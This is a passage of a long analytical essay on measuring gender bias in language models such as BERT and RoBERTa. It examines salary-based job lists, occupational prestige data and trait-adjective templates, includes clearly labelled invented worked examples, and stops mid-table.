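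This also means that a list with a higher share may not lean male more strongly. Suppose the job titles had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the negative adjectives had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The shares would be about 88% and 79%, close to the real ones, but the adjectives would lean male twice as strongly on average.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues had a similar problem, because they recorded only which pronoun was more likely. A probability of 0.51 for the male pronoun would have counted the same as one of 0.99. They therefore dropped sentences in which the two probabilities differed by less than 0.1, a cutoff the employment test did not have. The difference was well above 0.1 in most of their sentences.

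The salary file also lists employees rather than jobs. In the 2016 file, 9,228 employees shared only 385 job titles, or about 24 employees per title. If the edition Kurita and colleagues used, from a year later, had a similar number of titles, the top 1,000 records must have included many repeats. They don't say whether they counted each title once. If they counted every record, a title held by 50 well-paid employees would have had 50 times the influence of a title held by one, and the 88.5% could depend heavily on a few common jobs.

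The number of adjectives is slightly uncertain too. Of 234 adjectives, 187 would be 79.9% and 188 would be 80.3%, so no whole number gives the reported 80.0%. No count out of 292 gives 78.9% either. Perhaps a few words on each list never received a score. This would hardly affect the result, but the percentages may not have been calculated from the list sizes given in the paper.

The templates also suit some lists better than others. "She is honest" is ordinary English, but "She is manager" lacks an article, and a technology skill can produce a sentence like "he can do Microsoft Excel". Kurita and colleagues avoided ungrammatical sentences in their check against the WEAT lists but did not do so for the job titles.

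It is hard to know which way awkward sentences would push the results. Shrestha and colleagues used pseudo-perplexity to measure how predictable a sentence is to a model, with lower scores for more predictable sentences. For the larger version of BERT, "She is a considerate person" scored 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" scored 13.8. When they tested the large version of RoBERTa on words for conscientiousness, they found significant gender differences mainly in sentences that scored below 20. This suggests that awkward sentences may hide an association rather than create one. But the predictable sentences were also the most numerous, which makes a significant result easier to get.

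The baseline causes a further problem for the skills. In "he can do ___", the most likely words for the blank are probably "it" and "this", not the names of programs. The score for a program may therefore depend more on the difference between "he can do it" and "he can do Excel" than on whether BERT associates computing with men.

The results for traits can change direction with different wording. Shrestha and colleagues tested the same version of BERT on nine groups of positive traits, using six templates such as "my father is a cautious person" and 94 pairs of gendered words. All nine groups leaned slightly female, with scores between −0.08 and −0.36, and gender explained at most about 1% of the variation. They also used different adjectives, so the wording of the templates may not be the only reason the results differ. Either way, it is hard to treat the 80.0% for positive traits as a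 general fact about BERT.

### Is a general male lean a bias?

The employment test was only a short illustration in a paper about a new way of measuring bias, and Kurita and colleagues never claim that BERT links men with high pay in particular. Their conclusion is about male pronouns, and a male offset across all four lists would fit it well. The lack of a low-salary list matters more when someone cites the 88.5% as evidence of a stereotype about salary or prestige.

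A general male lean may also be a bias worth measuring. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues distinguish "skew", a model's overall preference for one gender, from "stereotype", its tendency to match each job with the gender that mostly does it. A model that used "he" for every profession would have no stereotype, but it would still present the whole workforce as male.

They calculate both from F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. An F1 score combines how often a model's answers for one gender are right with the share of that gender's cases it finds. Each WinoBias sentence has one version in which the pronoun matches the job's majority gender and another in which it does not.

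| BERT's F1 score | Pronoun matches the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Male pronouns | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Female pronouns | 31.4 | 8.2 |

Skew is the average gap between the rows, 43.8, and stereotype is the average gap between the columns, 17.3. BERT's overall preference for male pronouns was therefore more than twice as large as its tendency to follow job stereotypes. When the researchers replaced the occupations with the names Alice and Bob, the F1 scores were 95.5 for female pronouns and 95.3 for male ones, so an inability to handle female pronouns doesn't explain the preference.

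The skew of 43.8 also supports the conclusion that BERT prefers male pronouns, but it comes from raw probabilities, while the employment test measures changes from a baseline. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tried a correction modelled on the 2019 score, dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability with the occupations hidden. BERT's skew fell only slightly, to 41.6, so its preference for "he" when the occupations are hidden does not fully explain its male lean on these sentences.

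With RoBERTa, however, the same correction turned a skew of 9.2 towards female pronouns into a skew of 46.6 towards male ones. Correcting for a baseline can therefore create a male skew that the model's actual predictions do not have. To rule this out for the employment test, one would need the raw probabilities of "he" and "she" for each list as well as the corrected scores.

A résumé filter with a general bias towards men could put women at a disadvantage for every job, whereas one that followed stereotypes could favour men for some jobs and women for others. The employment test did not involve résumés or a filter, so it gives a reason to test such systems but does not show that either effect would occur.

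## Does a list of highly paid jobs measure prestige?

A list of highly paid jobs measures prestige only roughly. Well-paid jobs tend to be prestigious, but jobs held mostly by women often pay less than other jobs of similar prestige. A list chosen by salary can therefore leave out respected jobs that a model may link to women. The list that Kurita and colleagues used is also limited because every job on it comes from one county government.

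### The payroll of one county

The 2019 paper doesn't include the 1,000 job titles, but the pay tables in Montgomery County's *Personnel Management Review* (2017) give a good idea of who was on the list. At the end of 2016, 1,046 full-time employees were in pay grades with an average salary above $102,000.

| Group | Full-time employees | Average salary, lowest to highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3 | $193,122 to $208,998 |
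| General managers (Manager I, II and III) | 388 | $122,735 to $170,290 |
| Police, fire, corrections and sheriff's managers | 406 | $102,386 to $166,003 |
| Other senior staff | 249 | $105,938 to $165,231 |

Almost two fifths were supervisors in the uniformed services, and nearly as many were general managers. These shares are only estimates, because people in the same grade earn different amounts and Kurita's team used the file for 2017. Their file also had only 6,882 records, although the county had 9,219 permanent employees at the end of 2016, and they don't explain the difference.

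Many prestigious jobs could not have been on the list. PFM's *Executive Compensation Study* (2016), a consultants' report for the county, treats the public schools and Montgomery College as separate employers, so the county payroll would not include their teachers and professors. The payroll also has no airline pilots or investment bankers. PFM compared 12 of the county's senior posts with similar ones at large organisations in the Washington area, and 10 of the county's posts paid less than the median. The county's finance director, for example, earned $216,336, while the median for chief financial officers was $430,447. However, the county generally paid its executives more than the median for other large local governments in the area.

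Some of the job titles reveal little about the job. "Manager III" is a grade rather than an occupation, and in one pay comparison the county matches it to "Recruiting (Employment) Manager" from a salary survey of 228 employers in the region. The numbering is also inconsistent, since an Accountant/Auditor III ranks above an Accountant/Auditor I, but Manager I is the highest of the three management grades. It is hard to know what level of pay or prestige BERT could infer from "___ is Manager III".

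Repeated titles are a bigger problem. Montgomery County had 243 people in the grade of Manager III, 49% of them women, and most of them probably earned enough to be in the top 1,000. If Kurita and colleagues counted every record, the score of this one title could have determined nearly a quarter of their result. The title would also probably have leaned male, because 88.5% of the 1,000 records did, and the 115 that leaned female are too few to include all the Manager III records.

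Salaries also depend on length of service. Most county employees below the top of their pay range qualify for a raise of 3.5% a year. The range for grade 28, which includes senior information technology specialists, ran from $71,345 to $118,992, a gap of about 15 such raises, so a cutoff near $102,000 would put only some of these specialists on the list. Employees in some jobs could hardly reach the cutoff. The pay range ended at about $97,900 for a Community Health Nurse II and about $85,000 for a Librarian I, while a police sergeant could earn up to $103,500.

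Overtime may also have affected the list. The 2016 edition on OpenML has separate columns for annual salary, gross pay and overtime, and 6,311 of the 9,228 employees have an overtime figure. Kurita and colleagues say they sorted by salary, which suggests they left overtime out. If they had used gross pay, police officers and firefighters who worked many extra hours could have displaced managers with higher salaries.

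Montgomery County's *Average Salary by Job Classification*, which gives the average salary for each job title and grade, is a better source for this purpose. Using it would remove the repeated titles and reduce the effect of seniority, but all the jobs would still come from one employer.

### How closely pay follows prestige

Surveys measure prestige directly, so researchers don't need to infer it from pay. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, people sorted 90 cards, each with a job title, into nine boxes on a ladder from the lowest social standing to the highest. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015) turned such ratings into prestige scores in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*. The ratings came from 1,001 people and covered 860 job titles.

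*Occupational Prestige* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides newer ratings for 1,029 occupations. Those with high prestige tend to require skills such as critical thinking and reading comprehension. Some tests of language models now use these ratings instead of salaries. For example, *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to choose 18 occupations of differing prestige for a test of 12 models.

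Kurita and colleagues cite *Trait-Based and Sex-Based Discrimination in Occupational Prestige, Occupational Salary, and Hiring*, a 1991 study by Glick, as evidence that gender-stereotyped attributes are strongly associated with both salary and prestige. Glick recruited 61 adults at a YMCA in Appleton, Wisconsin, many of them parents waiting for their children. These adults rated the prestige and salary of 46 jobs on scales from 1 to 5, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Eight of the ten jobs with the highest salary ratings were also among the ten with the highest prestige ratings.

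The correlation of 0.91 is weaker support for using salary as a proxy than it looks, because the salaries were the participants' own impressions, and people who respect a job may assume that it pays well. Their salary ratings correlated at 0.78 with actual weekly pay, so the correlation between actual pay and prestige may well be lower than 0.91. The 46 jobs also ranged from short-order cook to lawyer. Such a wide range tends to raise a correlation, and a list of only well-paid jobs covers a much narrower range.

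Even in these data, some jobs rank quite differently on the two measures.

| Job | Prestige rating | Salary rating | Estimated share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3.55 | 2.90 | 16.5% |
| Nurse | 3.54 | 3.29 | 76.9% |
| Paramedic | 3.49 | 3.05 | 27.5% |
| Construction worker | 2.51 | 3.52 | 10.5% |
| Used car salesperson | 2.09 | 2.84 | 11.6% |

Construction workers would come before nurses and police officers in a list chosen by salary, but after them in a list chosen by prestige. Christ, Fleming and colleagues, who study prestige and health, give firefighters, academics and schoolteachers as examples of people whose social status may be higher than their income suggests.

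Pay and prestige can also change separately over time. *Changing Work, Unchanged Status*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares American prestige ratings from 1989 and 2012. Pay gaps between occupations have grown since the 1980s, but the ranking of occupations by prestige stayed much the same. Prestige is also only one kind of esteem. *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024) rates 576 job titles separately for prestige and for value to society.

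### Who does the job, and what it requires

Glick was mainly interested in two aspects of a job that earlier studies had mixed together: the share of its workers who are women, and whether it requires traits that people consider masculine or feminine. For example, participants estimated that most interior designers were women, but the job scored high on masculine traits and low on feminine ones.

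The participants therefore rated how important 20 traits were for success in each job, rather than describing the people who held it. Ten traits came from a standard list of masculine traits and ten from a list of feminine ones. Participants also estimated the percentage of women in each job, and their estimates closely tracked census figures, with a correlation of 0.92.

Glick then used multiple regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to an outcome when the other factors stay the same. Each percentage below is the share of the variation between jobs that one factor explained and the other two did not.

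| Factor | Prestige | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine traits | 42% (higher prestige) | 36% (higher pay) |
| Feminine traits | 9% (higher prestige) | No significant effect |
| Share of women | No significant effect | 8% (lower pay) |

Jobs that needed masculine traits had more prestige and better pay. Jobs that needed feminine traits had somewhat more prestige but not better pay. Jobs with a high share of women paid less, even compared with jobs that needed similar traits, but their prestige was not significantly different.

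In Glick's results, salary underestimates the prestige of jobs that women mostly do. This is a serious problem for using salary as a proxy for prestige in a test of gender bias. Choosing jobs by salary would tend to exclude these jobs, so the list could lean male even if the model did not associate prestige with men at all. If salary were just an imprecise measure of prestige, the errors would add noise but might not favour either gender.

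The study is old and fairly small, but later work has found similar exceptions. According to *Socioeconomic indexes for occupations*, which used prestige ratings from 1989 and data from the 1990 census, many common occupations, especially those held by women, don't fit the usual relationship between prestige, education and earnings. The conference poster *Gender and Occupational Status* (Eareckson and Heilman, 2023) reported an even larger difference, with male-dominated jobs having higher earnings but lower perceived prestige. A second study with 401 participants found the same pattern for prestige. If this holds generally, a list of prestigious jobs could contain more women's jobs than a list of highly paid ones.

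### Pay and the share of women

The share of men and women in each job is a possible confounder in the salary test, meaning a third factor related to both pay and the model's bias score. The model could associate well-paid jobs with men simply because mostly men do them.

In Glick's table, women made up an estimated 24% of workers on average in the ten jobs with the highest salary ratings, compared with 68% in the ten with the lowest. The estimated share was below 40% in each of the ten highest-rated jobs. A model that associated each job with its majority gender would therefore link all ten to "he", even if it had no information about pay.

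The relationship between pay and gender is less regular in current payroll data. *Salary by Gender* (2025) lists the number of women and men in each salary band among local government employees in Nashville. Women were 52% of employees paid less than $60,000 and 29% of those paid $100,000 or more. But their share was lowest, at 22%, among employees paid between $100,000 and $110,000, and it rose to 40% among those paid more than $160,000. The gender balance of a "high-salary" list can therefore depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

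The share of women in a list of well-paid jobs can also depend on the kind of work. *Women's Representation in 60 Occupations from 1972 to 2010* found that many more women had entered high-status jobs by 2010, but that few worked in jobs that deal mainly with things rather than people. A list of engineers and pilots could therefore have far fewer women than a list of doctors and lawyers, even if the jobs have similar status.

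Adjusting for the share of women would still leave differences in the traits that people associate with a job. In a second study, Glick asked career and personnel professionals to read descriptions of job applicants and rate how suitable they were for various jobs. He varied the applicants' names (Joan or John) and personalities. For jobs with about equal numbers of women and men, the name made no difference to the ratings, but the personality did. Applicants with masculine traits scored 3.46 out of 5 for jobs that needed such traits and 2.29 for jobs that needed feminine ones. So a job that women and men do equally often can have a masculine image, and a model might learn that association.

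### Does prestige itself depend on gender?

Using prestige ratings instead of salaries would help less if people rated a job lower because women do it, since the ratings would then partly measure gender composition. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed.

*Gender and Perceptions of Occupational Prestige* (Crawley, 2014) reports two studies with 387 college students. The students assigned occupations about the same prestige and salary whether the description said that most of the workers were men or women. But they thought a job required more education when most of the workers were men. Crawley contrasts these results with similar studies from 20 years earlier, in which participants devalued women's occupations more openly.

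Work in Progress' *How the “prestige penalty” keeps us from crossing gender lines* (2017) compared the prestige ratings that male and female titles for the same job received in the General Social Survey. People generally rated a job as more prestigious when the title referred to a man, unless they associated the job with women. Only 73 to 84 people rated each title, so any single difference is uncertain, although the differences were in the same direction.

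The two results may be compatible. Crawley's students read about the workers in an occupation as a group, and some may have realised what the study was about. A title such as "policewoman" makes the reader think of one person, and a survey respondent sorting 90 cards has little reason to suspect a test of gender bias. Such titles may therefore reveal a bias that Crawley's method misses, or people may treat an individual woman differently from an occupation full of women.

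Prestige ratings remain a more direct choice than salary ratings for testing language models. In Glick's data, prestige ratings correlated at −0.41 with the share of women, compared with −0.55 for salary ratings, so prestige was less closely tied to gender composition. A researcher would still need to account for that correlation.

### Do models follow the workforce or the stereotype?

A job's gender composition is hard to separate from people's beliefs about who does it, but *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models with both.

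The researchers asked each model to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, without mentioning gender. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations, which gave 7,950 stories per model. A program then inferred the main character's gender from the name. It agreed with human judgement in 98.77% of the 3,000 stories the researchers checked by hand.

The models wrote mostly about women. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 of the occupations, while at least 80% were male in only 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to be more helpful and less harmful may be the cause. GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the newer models differ from GPT-2 XL in many other ways.

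Although many of the characters were women, the order of the occupations was still familiar. The researchers ranked the occupations by the share of male characters and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the share of men in each occupation in US labour statistics, and the other on people's ratings of how male each occupation seemed, from a study published in 2003. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

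| Model | Agreement with labour statistics | Agreement with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.56 | 0.65 |

All ten models agreed more closely with the stereotype ratings than with the labour statistics. Assuming no ties, the models on average put about 78% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the labour statistics and about 82% in the same order as the ratings.

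The difference is consistent but small, and it has other possible explanations. The labour statistics often combine jobs that have separate ratings. For example, "writer" and "author" share one workforce figure. This makes the statistics less precise and could lower their agreement with the models. The ratings are also about 20 years older than the labour statistics. If much of the models' training text describes an older workforce, the models could match the older ratings better without following stereotypes.

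A count of male-leaning jobs would not have shown this ranking, because it would mostly reflect the models' general preference for women. None of the rankings used pay or prestige, so the study can't show whether either affects which gender the models choose.

Whether a lean toward one gender counts as bias depends on the standard of comparison. In *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave models ambiguous sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. They scored each occupation from −1 to 1 according to how much more often the model chose it for one gender than for the other. They then calculated the average absolute score and the slope of a line relating the scores to the actual share of women or men in each job. A model that treats the genders equally has an average of 0, and one that exactly reflects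 the workforce has a slope of 2.

GPT-4o mini was the most biased of the 17 models in the study by the standard of equal treatment, with an average of 0.57, but the least biased by the standard of accuracy, because its slope of 2.10 was the closest to the workforce figures. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest average, 0.07, but a slope of only 0.09. Likewise, if men hold most of the jobs on a salary list, a model's lean toward men could be a failure of equal treatment, an accurate reflection of the workforce, or both.

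### A worked comparison of salary tiers

The invented figures below show how a conclusion about pay can change once other factors are included. Prestige is on a scale from 1 to 9, and frequency is the number of times a job title appears in a million words of training text. The score is the log probability bias score, where a positive value means the model associates the job more with men.

| Job | Pay | Prestige | Share of women | Frequency | Score |
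|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | $240,000 | 9 | 30% | 10 | +0.64 |
| Airline pilot | $240,000 | 7 | 10% | 1 | +0.58 |
| Engineer | $120,000 | 7 | 20% | 100 | +0.76 |
| Pharmacist | $120,000 | 7 | 60% | 1 | +0.08 |
| Electrician | $60,000 | 5 | 10% | 1 | +0.58 |
| Schoolteacher | $60,000 | 7 | 80% | 10 | +0.04 |
| Cashier | $30,000 | 2 | 70% | 10 | −0.24 |
| Childcare worker | $30,000 | 4 | 90% | 1 | −0.38 |

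The simplest analysis compares the four best-paid jobs with the other four. The best-paid jobs all lean male, with an average score of +0.515. Only two of the lower-paid jobs lean male, and the average for all four is 0. On its own, this comparison suggests that the model links high pay with men.

Individual jobs raise doubts about this conclusion. Pilots earn four times as much as electricians, but both jobs score +0.58, and women make up 10% of each. Engineers and pharmacists have equal pay and prestige, but engineers score much higher. The share of women in a job seems to matter more to its score than the salary does.

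A regression can include all the factors at once:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1\log_2(\text{pay}) + b_2\,\text{prestige} + b_3\,\text{women} + b_4\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Here *women* is the share of women, from 0 to 1. Because pay is on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the coefficient $b_1$ is the change in score when pay doubles and the other factors stay the same. A rise from $30,000 to $60,000 therefore counts as much as one from $120,000 to $240,000. The equation includes frequency because a model may have learned little about rare job titles, and how common a title is may vary with pay.

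The estimate for pay depends on which of these factors the researcher includes:

| Factors in the regression | Change in score when pay doubles |
|---|---|
| Pay only | +0.29 |
| Pay and share of women | +0.10 |
| Pay, share of women and prestige | −0.13 |
| Pay, share of women, prestige and frequency | −0.10 |

When pay is the only predictor in the regression, doubling the salary raises the odds of "he" to "she" by about a third. Adding the share of women removes almost two thirds of this effect, and adding prestige as well reverses it, so that doubling the salary lowers the odds by about 10%. In this full regression, each step up the prestige scale adds 0.10 to the score, and each additional 10 percentage points of women subtracts 0.12. The model in this example therefore associates prestige with men but, among jobs with the same prestige and share of women, associates higher pay slightly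 with women.

A real study would need many more jobs. In this example, pay and prestige correlate at 0.87, so the regression has little information to separate them. If the electrician scored +0.28 instead of +0.58, the full regression would give +0.07 for pay instead of −0.10. Even with several hundred jobs, a researcher should report the uncertainty of each estimate and check whether a few titles determine the result.

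The meaning of the adjusted result also depends on why pay and gender composition are related. The American Sociological Association's *Words Matter When It Comes to Wages, Prestige Linked to Female-Associated Jobs* describes research by Jiang in which the lower cultural value of female-associated occupations explained 22.4% to 25.9% of the negative link between an occupation's association with women and its hourly wages. If a job pays less partly because people associate it with women, its pay is not independent of gender. A regression can estimate how a model treats jobs with the same share of women but different pay, but the unadjusted gap still describes what a user would see across the actual jobs.

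## Do positive and negative adjectives measure gender stereotypes?

Positive and negative adjectives can show whether a model links one gender with more flattering words, but they are a poor test for stereotypes. Many stereotypes of women are favourable, such as the belief that women are warm and caring. A list of positive adjectives mixes these traits with others that people associate with men, such as confidence. A strongly stereotyped model can therefore score the same as a model with no stereotypes.

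### What the trait list contains

The adjectives in the 2019 employment test come from *638 Primary Personality Traits*, a web page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists 234 positive, 112 neutral and 292 negative traits. Kurita and colleagues tested the positive and negative groups but not the neutral one. About four fifths of the traits in each tested group leaned towards "he".

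A few entries refer to gender directly. The page lists "Masculine (Manly)" as positive and "Effeminate" and "Maternal" as neutral, but does not include "Feminine". "Gallant" and "Debonair", both listed as positive, usually describe men. If a model is more likely to use "he" with "masculine", that follows from the word's meaning and is not evidence of a stereotype.

The division of adjectives into positive and negative is also debatable. "Strong-willed" and "Weak-willed" are both classed as negative, as is "Assertive", while "Uncomplaining" and "Tractable" are classed as positive. Shrestha and colleagues, who took their trait words from psychological research, classified several of the same words differently.

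| Word | MIT page | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Negative | Positive |
| Assertive | Negative | Positive for extroversion, negative for serenity |
| Liberal | Positive | Positive for empathy, negative for order |
| Conservative | Neutral | Positive for order, negative for empathy |
| Obedient | Neutral | Positive |
| Emotional | Neutral | Negative |

The neutral group includes some of the traits that matter most for gender stereotypes, such as "Ambitious", "Aggressive", "Competitive" and "Emotional". Leaving this group out makes sense when comparing positive and negative adjectives, but it removes many of the traits that a test of stereotypes would need.

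The page also misspells some traits, such as "Herioc", "Maticulous" and "Cantakerous". Unless a researcher corrects them, BERT splits them into word fragments that mean very little. However, only about nine of the 526 positive and negative traits are obviously misspelled, so the effect on the percentages would be small.

### Favourable stereotypes

Valence is how favourable or unfavourable a word is. A stereotype also attributes particular traits to a group. In 1984 Eagly and Steffen chose two kinds of trait as the most important in beliefs about gender, because research had documented them so often. Agentic traits, such as ambition and independence, concern asserting oneself and achieving things. Communal traits, such as warmth and kindness, concern caring for others. The stereotype is that men are more agentic and women more communal.

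*Gender stereotypes have changed* (Eagly and colleagues, 2020) tracked these beliefs by combining 16 national US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents. The polls asked whether a trait was truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Over the period, the belief that communal traits are truer of women grew, while the belief that agentic traits are truer of men stayed the same. For competence traits, more people came to see the sexes as equal.

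The abstract gives "affectionate" and "emotional" as examples of communion, "ambitious" and "courageous" as examples of agency, and "intelligent" and "creative" as examples of competence. The MIT page lists "Courageous", "Intelligent" and "Creative" as positive and "Emotional" and "Ambitious" as neutral. It does not include "affectionate". The 2019 test therefore covered both examples of competence and one of agency, but neither example of communion.

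In the 1990s the psychologists Eagly and Mladinic found that people tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, which researchers call the "women-are-wonderful" effect. This favourable view does not protect women from discrimination. In *Are leader stereotypes masculine?*, Koenig and colleagues (2011) point out that the stereotypes that harm women as leaders are not mainly negative, since people regard women as the nicer and kinder sex. They cite a survey of 705 women at the level of vice president or above in large American companies, in which 72% agreed that stereotypes about women's roles and abilities held women back from the highest positions.

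Eagly and Karau's role congruity theory offers an explanation. According to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the theory holds that people see a mismatch between the female role and the role of a leader, so they rate women's potential for leadership lower and judge the same behaviour less favourably in a female leader than in a male one. On this account, an employer could think highly of women in general and still pass over a woman for promotion. Rudman, Greenwald and McGhee (2001) cite a study in which men and women had similarly negative implicit attitudes towards women in authority, although their stated attitudes differed.

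Some stereotypes of women are unfavourable too. *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) argues that people expect women to be kind in public but also believe that women are more likely than men to undermine others in private for their own benefit. If so, "Scheming" and "Devious", both on the MIT page's negative list, might be associated more with women. "Domineering" is harder to predict because it describes an excess of agency, a trait people associate with men, but people also use it to criticise assertive women.

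Both positive and negative adjectives can thus be agentic or communal, so comparing positive with negative words can miss this distinction entirely. The invented scores below are for two models. The first leans male by +0.5 on every adjective and has no stereotypes. The second has the same lean, but adds 0.4 for agentic words and subtracts 0.4 for words that suggest softness or concern for others.

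| Adjective | Valence | Content | Model without stereotypes | Model with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Favourable | Agentic | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Warm | Favourable | Communal | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Arrogant | Unfavourable | Agentic | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Submissive | Unfavourable | Communal | +0.5 | +0.1 |

In each model, the favourable words and the unfavourable words both average +0.5, and every word leans male. Only comparing agentic with communal words distinguishes the models, with a difference of 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

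Comparing positive and negative adjectives can still detect a general link between one gender and unpleasant words. The 2019 test found no clear sign of such a link in BERT, but that result gives very little evidence about whether BERT linked women with warmth or men with ambition.

### Nine groups of traits in seven models

Shrestha and colleagues replaced the single list of positive adjectives with nine groups, each for one aspect of character or personality. Four came from research on virtues: empathy, order, resourcefulness and serenity. The other five matched the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists commonly use: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The empathy group contains 13 words, including "compassionate", "considerate" and "friendly".

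They put these words into six templates with 94 pairs of gendered words, such as "mother" and "father" or "czarina" and "czar". To find natural templates, they collected short sentences from Wikipedia, a collection of books and GPT-4 output, looked for common grammatical patterns, and reviewed the results by hand. This gave roughly 1,400 to 4,100 sentences per model, depending on the template and the trait group.

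For each sentence they calculated the same quantity as Kurita and colleagues, the change in the log probability of the gendered word when the trait becomes visible. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that treats the templates and trait words as random samples from all those a researcher might have chosen:

$$\text{association} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{male} + t + w + e$$

Here *male* is 1 for a male word and 0 for a female one, *t* is an adjustment for the template, *w* is an adjustment for the trait word, and *e* is the residual. The bias score is $b_1$, the gap between male and female words. A positive value means the model associates the traits more with male words than with female ones.

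The regression weights each sentence by 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable sentences. "She is a considerate person" therefore counts almost eight times as much as "She is a concerned person".

Shrestha's team also calculated how much of the variation in the association scores gender explained. They called a model unbiased on a group of traits if gender explained less than 1% of the variation, even when the gap was statistically significant. They counted 1% to 9% as a small effect and 9% to 25% as a medium one.

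| Model | Parameters (millions) | Bias scores across the nine groups | Most variation explained by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 12 | −0.47 to +0.05 | 0.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | −0.56 to +0.12 | 0.4% |
| DistilBERT | 66 | −0.37 to −0.05 | 3.7% |
| BERT-base | 110 | −0.36 to −0.08 | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | −0.43 to +0.54 | 2.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 | +0.35 to +1.01 | 4.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | −1.08 to −0.26 | 12.7% |

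Most effects were small or negligible. Of the two largest models, BERT-large favoured male words in all nine groups and RoBERTa-large favoured female words in all nine. The only medium effects were in RoBERTa-large, for serenity and extroversion. The larger models generally favoured one gender more strongly, but Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that size was the cause, because the models also differ in their training text and methods.

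A score can be large even when gender has a small effect, because the gendered words differ so much from one another. BERT-large scored +0.99 on empathy, but gender explained only 3% to 4% of the variation. When the researchers kept just seven common pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", the empathy score fell to +0.39 and the emotional stability score fell from +1.01 to +0.28. But the share of variation that gender explained stayed about the same or rose slightly. Less common words therefore accounted for much of the size of the original scores.

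The study's groups allow a rough comparison of agency with communion, although it was not designed for that purpose. The empathy and agreeableness groups contain mostly communal words, while the resourcefulness and extroversion groups contain many agentic ones.

| Trait group | Example words | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Compassionate, considerate | +0.99 | −0.70 |
| Agreeableness | Kind, warm | +0.61 | −0.77 |
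| Resourcefulness | Confident, independent | +0.86 | −0.74 |
| Extroversion | Assertive, bold | +0.71 | −0.86 |

If the models had followed the stereotype, the two communal groups would lean more female than the two agentic groups. In BERT-large, both pairs average about +0.8. In RoBERTa-large, the communal pair averages −0.74 and the agentic pair −0.80, so the agentic traits lean slightly more female, the opposite of the stereotype. Each model seems to have had a general gender lean that applied to both kinds of trait.

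The researchers compared their results with studies of self-rated personality, in which women score higher on agreeableness and men on emotional stability. RoBERTa-large matched the first difference and BERT-large the second. But each model leaned toward one gender on every group of traits, so it would have matched some human difference whatever the traits were. Also, self-ratings measure how people describe themselves, which may differ from the stereotypes they hold about others.

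### Adding the opposite traits

Shrestha and colleagues ran a further experiment with RoBERTa-large to check whether the female lean depended on using only positive traits. They added an opposite for each word, such as "impatient" for "patient", and reversed the sign of the opposite's score. They also dropped two templates, including one that begins "People admire", because these made sense only with positive traits.

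The reversal separates a real association from a general lean towards one gender. If a model links women with patience, "patient" should lean female and "impatient" should lean male. After the reversal, both scores count towards a link between women and patience, so the combined score stays strongly negative. If the model instead favours female words in any sentence about personality, both adjectives lean female and their scores cancel out after the reversal.

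RoBERTa-large's scores mostly cancelled out. Serenity went from −1.00 to −0.08, extroversion from −0.76 to −0.07 and agreeableness from −0.70 to −0.01. If the positive and negative words counted equally, the negative serenity words would have scored about −0.84 before the reversal, nearly the same female lean as the positive ones. The apparent match with people's self-ratings on agreeableness also disappeared.

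Shrestha and colleagues give a different explanation. In the groups where the lean vanished, the sentences with negative traits were more predictable, with pseudo-perplexities 43% to 91% lower, so they had more weight in the regression. They suggest the greater predictability may reflect the large share of news in RoBERTa's training text. The weights affect the exact figures, and the −0.84 would shrink if the negative words counted more, but weighting alone can't remove a genuine stereotype. If "impatient" had leaned male as strongly as "patient" leaned female, both would have had the same value after the reversal, so no choice of weights would have brought their average near zero.

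Resourcefulness was the only group with a remaining effect, at −0.40. Its positive words include "confident", "courageous" and "independent", and its negative words include "weak", "dependent" and "cowardly". So RoBERTa-large linked agentic traits with women slightly more than with men, contrary to the stereotype.

The same design would have improved the 2019 test. Kurita and colleagues used both positive and negative adjectives, but the MIT page does not pair them as opposites. "Cold" and "Weak" are both negative, although a stereotype of men as tough and unfeeling would link "Cold" with men and "Weak" with women.

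The researchers also tried to remove the bias by training RoBERTa-large further on text with the genders swapped. This reduced its bias scores by 56% to 98%, although a small effect remained for serenity (−0.39). They tested only positive traits before and after this training, so the lower scores don't show that any stereotype became weaker. The model could instead have lost a general preference for female words.

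### One extra word in the template

The results also depended heavily on the wording of the templates. Four of the six include the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality", and the other two are plain statements such as "my mother is cautious". Shrestha and colleagues added "personality" because some adjectives are ambiguous, such as "clean", which can describe a person's character or the state of their hands.

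| BERT-large, trait group | Templates without "personality" | Templates with "personality" | All six templates |
|---|---|---|---|
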